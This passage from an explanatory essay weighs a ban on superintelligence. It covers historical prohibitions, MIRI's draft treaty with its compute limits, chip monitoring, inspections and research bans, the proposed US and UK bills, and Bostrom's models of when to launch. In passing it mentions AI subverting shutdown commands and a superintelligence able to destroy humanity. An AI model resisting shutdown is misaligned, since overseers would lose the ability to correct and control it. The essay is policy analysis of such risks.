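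After that, governments mostly gave up on abolition and tried to limit the number of nuclear powers. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other countries accept inspections of their nuclear material and are supposed to get help with nuclear power in return. Many of them also have a nuclear-armed ally that promises to defend them, so they get much of the protection of a bomb without the expense of building one.

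Violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are easier to detect than violations of the ban on biological weapons. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, inspectors can weigh and count the material, and seismometers around the world pick up nuclear tests. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors until its defeat in 1991. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and went on to build an arsenal (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

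South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He had them dismantled, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and he told the world about the bombs in 1993. Inspectors went through years of records from the enrichment plant to check that no bomb material was missing. The bombs had lost most of their value to the government by the time it gave them up. It had wanted them partly because Cuban troops were fighting in Angola, next to territory that South Africa controlled, and those troops were leaving. Apartheid was also ending, and many people suspect that the white government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to its successors.

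The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes have not given up their weapons, and more than 12,000 warheads remain. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, but this is mostly a success of non-proliferation. Baruch proposed relinquishment when only one country had the weapon, and the proposal failed.

### CFCs, edited babies and dangerous viruses

The most successful prohibition concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it only required richer countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, later meetings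 tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996 for richer countries and 2010 for the rest. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined.

CFCs were valuable, but the companies that made them could sell the substitutes instead. Violations also show up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 metric tons a year, even though production had supposedly ended. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam factories were using CFC-11 illegally. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. A few years of cheating did little harm, since annual emissions in the 1980s had been more than twenty times as large as the increase.

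No worldwide treaty prohibits heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. Dozens of countries prohibit its use in a pregnancy, and scientific bodies have called it premature. In November 2018 it emerged that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later added a specific offense to its criminal code.

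Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and raised no public alarm, so the prohibition had depended on whether a few people spoke up. It has otherwise held quite well, with no other confirmed births, but there has been little reason to break it. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one, and current editing methods can cause unintended damage. The prohibition will face a harder test if editing becomes safe and parents want it for traits such as intelligence.

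The United States has also twice paused funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly to study it. In 2011 two laboratories announced they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals, and asked laboratories that already had grants to stop such work voluntarily.

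The wording immediately caused trouble because it covered work to give mice a form of MERS, which researchers needed to test drugs. The National Institutes of Health soon exempted several projects. In 2016 the agency let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, continue studying bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, on condition that it report immediately if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. The agency therefore relied on the researchers themselves to tell it whether their work had crossed the line. In 2021 it said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

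The pause ended in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. He also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Both pauses restricted only federal funding, so a laboratory with another source of money could carry on, though the 2025 order also asked for a plan to deal with research funded in other ways.

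### The cases compared

| Case | What people gave up | Value to those giving it up | Could outsiders see violations? | What replaced it | Who defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Development and production | Low for nuclear powers | Hardly | Nuclear deterrence, vaccines | The Soviet Union; allegedly North Korea and others |
| Chemical weapons | Development, production and use | Low against protected armies | Large stocks yes, small ones no | Conventional weapons | Syria; Russia, according to Western governments |
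| Nuclear weapons | Acquisition, by most countries | High | Usually | Protection by allies, help with nuclear power | North Korea, Iraq; three others never joined |
| CFCs | Production and use | Moderate | Yes, from air samples | Other chemicals | Factories in eastern China |
| Heritable genome editing | Use in pregnancy | Low so far | Hardly | Testing of embryos | He Jiankui |
| Gain-of-function research | US funding for some experiments | Disputed | Partly, from researchers' reports | Safer experiments, later case-by-case review | No proven case |

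The CFC ban worked better than any other prohibition here, and it had both a good substitute and a reliable way to detect violations. The Biological Weapons Convention had almost no way to detect violations, and its worst violation lasted about 20 years. But six cases are too few to separate the effect of one condition from another, and the convention was violated on a huge scale even though biological weapons had little value.

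### Were the sacrifices real?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases that suggest people have relinquished even technologies they wanted. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists about ten technologies whose progress or use seems to have been much slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators, for example, barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that people "make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces behind it are weaker than most people think.

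Her weaker examples include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where she concedes the skeptic's point that "maybe these just aren't useful". Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger examined three civilian cases in more detail, and *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from them.

Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, a form of geoengineering, might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year from global warming and cost only about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made it about ten times more expensive to build. Infecting volunteers with Covid to test vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran such a trial until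 several vaccines already had approval.

These sums are far larger than anything at stake in giving up anthrax bombs. But they are benefits to the whole world, which a developer may not be able to turn into profit. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, and it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by selling vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He could not say whether the temptation was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Restraint on geoengineering also has a simpler explanation, since the damage from warming is not yet very high and governments can still change their minds.

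The cases are better evidence for the power of social norms. Korzekwa points out that a company that infected volunteers without permission would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. People also blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful, so regulators lean toward caution even when it has serious drawbacks. A restriction can also strengthen itself over time. When countries stopped building nuclear plants, engineers stopped learning how to build them cheaply, and the plants became even less attractive.

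A norm that depends on a small profession can also disappear quickly. Climate scientists avoided geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

### The technologies nobody built

Another difficulty is that people remember failed prohibitions, while a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at Cambridge University, has argued that this makes people too pessimistic about restraint. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions weather weapons, radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and dozens of canceled nuclear weapons programs. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.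 By Maas's count, countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. His longer list has about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more study.

Undercounting successes could make restraint look much less effective than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 attempts at restraint failed and 20 succeeded, and that historians know about all of the failures but only a quarter of the successes. They would count 5 successes in 25 cases and conclude that restraint works 20 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent.

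But hidden violations distort the record in the opposite direction. A historian writing in 1978 could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the violations were still secret. Some technologies on Maas's list may also have been dropped for practical reasons. An airplane could not carry a reactor with enough shielding to protect the crew well, and long-range missiles soon made a nuclear-powered bomber unnecessary. Maas suggests that drivers in the early twentieth century turned away from electric cars partly because gasoline cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries may be enough to explain the change. He accepts that motives are hard to establish, and says that in a few cases people did hold back because of risk, treaties or public pressure.

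His work is good evidence against the claim that humanity always builds what it can. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a particular prohibition is to last, because nobody knows how many lasting or failed prohibitions are missing from his count.

### How superintelligence compares

AI developers expect to make very large profits and keep them. Korzekwa thinks companies can capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. He put annual AI funding at around $100 billion in 2023, and it has since grown several-fold. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology took many steps to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. Unlike a half-finished atomic bomb, each generation of AI models has customers.

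However, the value depends on what the builders believe. Grace argues that a superintelligence that would probably destroy the world when given a task would be worse than useless to its owner, so nobody would need to be forced not to build it. Few people have wanted to build a plague that would certainly kill them too. On this view, a ban becomes much easier to maintain if most developers come to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger. But so far, the companies that take the danger seriously have kept building because they hope to control the result.

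A ban on superintelligence would also be less clearly defined than the best earlier bans. A chemist can tell whether a gas is CFC-11, but superintelligence is more like gain-of-function research, where the forbidden ability may appear only after the experiment. Korzekwa notes that a nuclear power plant is recognizable early in its construction, but a data center training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine.

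AI hardware is easier to inspect than anything in biology. A secret laboratory can grow anthrax in ordinary fermenters, but training the most advanced AI models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which governments might monitor. That makes superintelligence more like nuclear weapons, the only highly valued technology in this section whose spread governments managed to slow. But after 80 years, enriching uranium still requires a recognizable plant, while the computation needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling.

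The Baruch Plan failed over the surrender of existing atomic weapons. A ban on superintelligence would avoid that problem because nobody has one yet, and the same is true of mirror life. The companies and countries closest to building a superintelligence are the most likely to break a ban, which could tolerate very few defectors. The world has survived nine nuclear powers and a period when foam makers illegally used CFCs. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, and that if it did, rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

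Superintelligence also has no agreed substitute. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical, and Japan can rely on American nuclear weapons. Aguirre proposes Tool AI as the replacement, but it would not satisfy a company that wants to replace whole workforces or a government that wants a decisive lead over its rivals. A country that gave up superintelligence would need some other assurance that its rivals were not building one, and no ally could lend it a superintelligence for protection as the United States does with its nuclear weapons.

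## Whether a ban on superintelligence could be defined, checked and enforced

A country that gave up superintelligence would want proof that its rivals had done the same. The most detailed plan for providing it is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. The paper contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with precedents from earlier treaties. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught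 up, so the agreement has to cover everyone. They concede that governments are not yet worried enough to sign it.

### A definition that works in time

Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, and nobody can be sure of that until the system has been built. The draft defines it as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. This describes the danger clearly but gives an inspector nothing to test, since the only conclusive evidence would be the destruction itself. The draft therefore adds a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Similarly, police can enforce a speed limit by proving how fast a driver was going, without proving that he would have crashed.

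The draft's main limit is on training compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, and compute is a crude substitute. A large model that only steers cars may be harmless, so the draft lets officials exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses they judge safe. The limit could also miss a small model made dangerous by a better training method, and that error is harder to fix.

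The American bill relies on capabilities instead, and the summary by Sanders and Casar gives no compute threshold. A new federal agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which assumes that people could destroy one after building it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they could. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would provide most of the protection. Once the pause ended, safety would depend on whether the agency's reviews identified a dangerous system early enough.

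Casar said the bill would also halt some narrower capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. These capabilities could be better warning signs than the bill's definition of superintelligence, because a regulator can test for them before a system surpasses people in most fields.

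In Britain, ControlAI has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and create powers to monitor and control AI. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it would also restrict the "precursors" of superintelligent AI. This is closer to MIRI's approach, since a precursor exists while there is still time to stop. But deciding what counts as a precursor raises the same difficulty as choosing a compute threshold.

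### Where the draft sets its limits

The draft measures hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Anyone could keep up to sixteen H100s without declaring them, so the last column below shows how long sixteen would take to reach each limit.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report of all code and data, written approval, and approved methods only | 7 days to 2 years |
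| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

The ban sets a low limit on the computation used to train a model. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Aguirre's training cap is 1,000 times higher. People could keep using existing models, including those with publicly downloadable weights, but nobody could train a new one above the limit. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

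They chose a low limit because, like Yudkowsky and Soares, they think nobody knows where the danger begins. That reasoning would justify almost any limit, however low. They support this one by noting that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, and they do not expect danger below 10^24 with 2025 algorithms. The limits apply to each training run separately, so inspectors would have to watch for developers who split one long run into several short ones.

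Training runs in the middle range would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized language model would need permission from the United States and China. The two countries would also be the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement by consensus. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who leads in AI. Other governments accepted a similar inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but AI is likely to matter to far more of their citizens than nuclear weapons technology did.

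### Finding the chips

Few companies can make the specialized chips that frontier training requires. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two or three firms dominate the market for the specialized memory they need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a small number of factories and follow each one to its data center. But China is developing its own supply chain, and MIRI's *Summary* warns that this kind of control will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act.

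Chips that people already own are harder to track. Under the draft, anyone whose chips are equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. The owners could still use them, and large data centers could stay where they are. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

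The treaty text allows 120 days to find and register every such cluster. An appendix gives a slower timetable for the smaller ones:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Uncertain |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly difficult |
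| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the detection target is slightly shorter than the time the owner would need to finish a prohibited run started on the first day. If inspectors took a month to find a cluster of 1,000 chips, its owner could complete two such runs. That would be a violation but probably not a catastrophe, since each run would use a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

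Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to make sure none of them hides a data center. But 1,000 chips draw only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. To find a cluster of that size, investigators would depend on sales records and interviews with people such as cooling-equipment installers.

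Sales records don't include smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Somebody who hid 10,000 of them could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 23 days. This danger should shrink with time, because AI chips usually last only a few years and a hidden project could not easily replace them if controls on new chips worked.

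### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors also have to distinguish training from permitted uses, such as running an existing chatbot. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let chatbots run but prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the owner's declared jobs to check the results. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

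Chips that securely reported their own activity would make most of these visits unnecessary. Current chips are not secure enough, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop.

Their plan is already out of date in one respect. It controls the training of new models much more closely than the use of old ones, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much to create a superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, inspectors would also have to check that permitted models were not doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues expected such checks to require more invasive controls, and thought they might become impossible if governments let capabilities grow for too long.

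Military and intelligence data centers are another weak point. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Few governments would sign without this provision, but sensitive sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

### Surprise inspections and informants

When members suspect a violation, the coalition could demand entry to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Until the inspectors got in, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors would find racks of AI chips easier to interpret than a fermenter, because the racks are unmistakable.

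The whole Executive Council must approve every surprise inspection, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Soviet veto in the Security Council created the same problem for the Biological Weapons Convention.

The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the coalition's technical staff learn and encouraging them to spy on each other. Either would probably treat a veto by the other as a sign of guilt. Smaller countries without large intelligence services would have much less information. Denying a vote to the country under suspicion would close the loophole, but the two most important governments might then refuse to sign.

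Informants might get around a veto. The draft cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent someone from reporting a violation, forbids retaliation against informants or their families, and offers them asylum. Scher and colleagues think people in a secret project might come forward because they fear superintelligence. That is plausible, but it took 17 years for an insider to reveal the true scale of the huge Soviet biological weapons program.

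### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Better algorithms would weaken the draft's compute limit, as they would Aguirre's caps, even if inspectors controlled every chip. Suppose that a dangerous system would take at least 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is 100 times the draft's limit. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a margin of *M* lasts

*t* = ln *M* / ln *r* years.

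| Yearly reduction in computation needed | How long a 100-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite. It is an average for past language models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a little under 2 to a little over 5. The other two rates are assumptions. A factor of 6 is just above that interval. A factor of 60 would require about two advances a year as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. AI that automates research might make a factor of 60 possible.

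The size of the margin is even less certain than the rate. If a dangerous system needs only 10 times the limit, the margin lasts 2.1 years at the historical rate.

The limit on undeclared chips would weaken as well. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually the inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong.

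This is why the draft restricts research, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training a model across many scattered computers, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

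Officials would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which would be banned. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

That condition is hard to apply. The transformer was first a method for machine translation, and a regulator in 2017 could easily have classed it as an application. The restrictions might also violate freedom of speech. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law was constitutional.

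Enforcement would concentrate on a fairly small group of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Inspectors could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists.

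But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few of them working with ordinary computers could escape notice. If LeCun's kind of system leads to superintelligence with far less computation, inspectors might be watching the wrong people and machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not withstand such a discovery.

A research ban can be useful even if it doesn't stop all research. If it slowed yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the 100-fold margin would last more than 11 years instead of 4.

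### Countries that refuse

Members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country that stayed out. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include phone processors. Most countries could not tolerate this for long. They would also have a good incentive to join because members could own AI chips and run approved systems on them. The pressure would be much weaker on a large country with its own chip industry.

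If diplomacy and sanctions failed, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions" under the draft, including sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in emergencies, force would be a last resort. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

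The draft justifies such attacks under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which protects the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers would deny that training an AI model is an armed attack. The Executive Council would review each use of force afterward, but it decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's agreement.

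Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for enforcement by sabotage or military force, including the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Russia does, so bombing a data center there could start a far worse war, and Russia would not have promised to respond with restraint unless it had joined the ban.

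The hardest case would be a violation by the United States or China. A member that wants to leave has to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its AI chips, but nobody could easily make either country do so, and it would still have its data centers. A government that expelled the inspectors could use 100,000 H100s to train a model on GPT-4's scale in just over two days, or one at Aguirre's much higher cap in about four months.

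The draft's commentary suggests ways to prevent this. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or keep important data centers in third countries that could confiscate them. They could also destroy all AI chips, after which a country might need a decade to rebuild its capacity. Scher and colleagues left these measures out of the treaty, partly because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough.

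Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also rely on the threat of sabotage to stop a dangerous project. MIRI criticizes that approach because it could raise tensions and end in war, yet the treaty its own researchers propose ultimately relies on the same threat. The treaty would make a mistaken attack less likely, because members would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, and registers and inspections would give them better information than spying alone. Without an agreement, a country that feared losing a race to superintelligence might also attack its rival, so MIRI thinks an American race would carry a significant risk of war too.

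A treaty backed by the threat of force probably makes war less likely than an open race would if the country being threatened is weak. A nuclear power might not believe the threat, and carrying it out could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. The agreement therefore depends on the major powers wanting to keep it.

### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose military and commercial secrets. The plan would hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and governments might have to compensate companies whose chips they took.

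They also admit that an authoritarian government could misuse a system that tracks researchers and concentrates AI hardware in a few places. They think the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. The danger from such a company does not show that a government would use its new powers well. They suggest defining those powers narrowly, requiring transparency, and having several countries control them jointly.

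Because few governments would accept all this at once, the plan also has a gradual version. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later limit training. Governments could also build what MIRI calls an "off switch", the technical and legal means of stopping AI development, before they agreed on whether to use it. This would postpone the political argument about a ban, but each year of delay adds to the number of chips that have to be found.

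### The bills in Washington and London

Under the American bill, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means it would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). These penalties are strong deterrents for American companies and their staff but would not affect foreign laboratories, so the bill also directs the government to use export controls and seek international agreements.

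Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) still gave it "long odds" in a Congress with a Republican majority. Common Dreams reported that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won both chambers in the November elections. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes by early January 2027.

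The British bill is no more likely to pass. Alex Sobel, an MP from the governing Labour Party, introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon that a country could possess, and would be as dangerous to its builder as to anyone else.

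Support among British politicians is wider than the bill's prospects suggest. California Insider reported that more than 100 had backed ControlAI's campaign by December 2025, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Browne, the former defence secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition of other countries. He pointed out in RUSI that Britain's AI Security Institute can evaluate models only if companies volunteer them. A British ban would at least bind Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although Google could move the work abroad. The ban's wider effect would depend on whether the United States and China joined, since most of the companies that could break it are in those two countries.

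## What a ban costs, how reliable it must be, and when it should end

Even if every country joined and obeyed a ban on superintelligence, people would lose any benefits a safe superintelligence could have brought. Whether the ban is worth that loss depends on how much safer a delay would make superintelligence, and on how likely the ban is to hold long enough for that to happen.

### What people would give up

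The largest loss from a ban would probably be medical. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Nobody can test that claim before a superintelligence exists. But those benefits would go far beyond what current research can be expected to deliver, since decades of work on aging have not produced a treatment that clearly slows it in people.

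Narrower systems such as AlphaFold can already do parts of medical research. In 2020 researchers at MIT used a small neural network to find halicin, an antibiotic that cured mice of drug-resistant infections. Doctors still cannot prescribe it. A new drug usually takes about ten years to reach patients, and most candidates fail in human trials. This is why Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates. Trials would also delay a superintelligence's cures, unless it could predict a drug's effects so well that regulators agreed to shorten the trials. Governments could also speed up trials without superintelligence.

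Economic gains depend more on generality. If AI did 80 percent of the work in every job and people had to do the rest, output per worker could rise at most fivefold, however fast the AI became. A system that could do everything would remove that limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that governments negotiating a ban would expect unrestricted AI to raise growth by a large and lasting amount. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow the fivefold gain, but MIRI's low limit on training might block much of it.

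A superintelligence might also protect people from other catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered pathogens. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI accounts for much of it and raise it if AI accounts for little. But people can make vaccines and air filters to protect against pathogens without a superintelligence. War is harder to prevent with narrow tools, but it is also unclear why rival governments would take a superintelligence's advice.

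### Whose lives count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. By his estimate, reducing that risk by one point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

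This reasoning treats a happy life that never begins as a loss. Many philosophers disagree and hold a person-affecting view, which judges an action by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age while they wait. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, records the same point.

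His 2026 paper works out what follows if only people now alive count. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately then increases life expectancy if *x*, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

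The 97 percent limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on valuing the last of them as much as the first. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years at 3 percent annually, the limit under Bostrom's formulas would be about 44 percent, even with the 1,400 years. The comparison is also between building now and never building, so it has little bearing on a moratorium.

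Bostrom therefore added time to the model. He assumed that safety research reduces the risk by a steady fraction each year, while people now alive keep dying. On those assumptions, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. The formula gives these results:

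| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |

In the first row, safety research hardly advances, so waiting achieves little and the model's optimal policy is to launch at a much higher risk. This follows from the arithmetic, but it is disturbing because it implies that people should accept more danger when researchers are worse at making AI safe.

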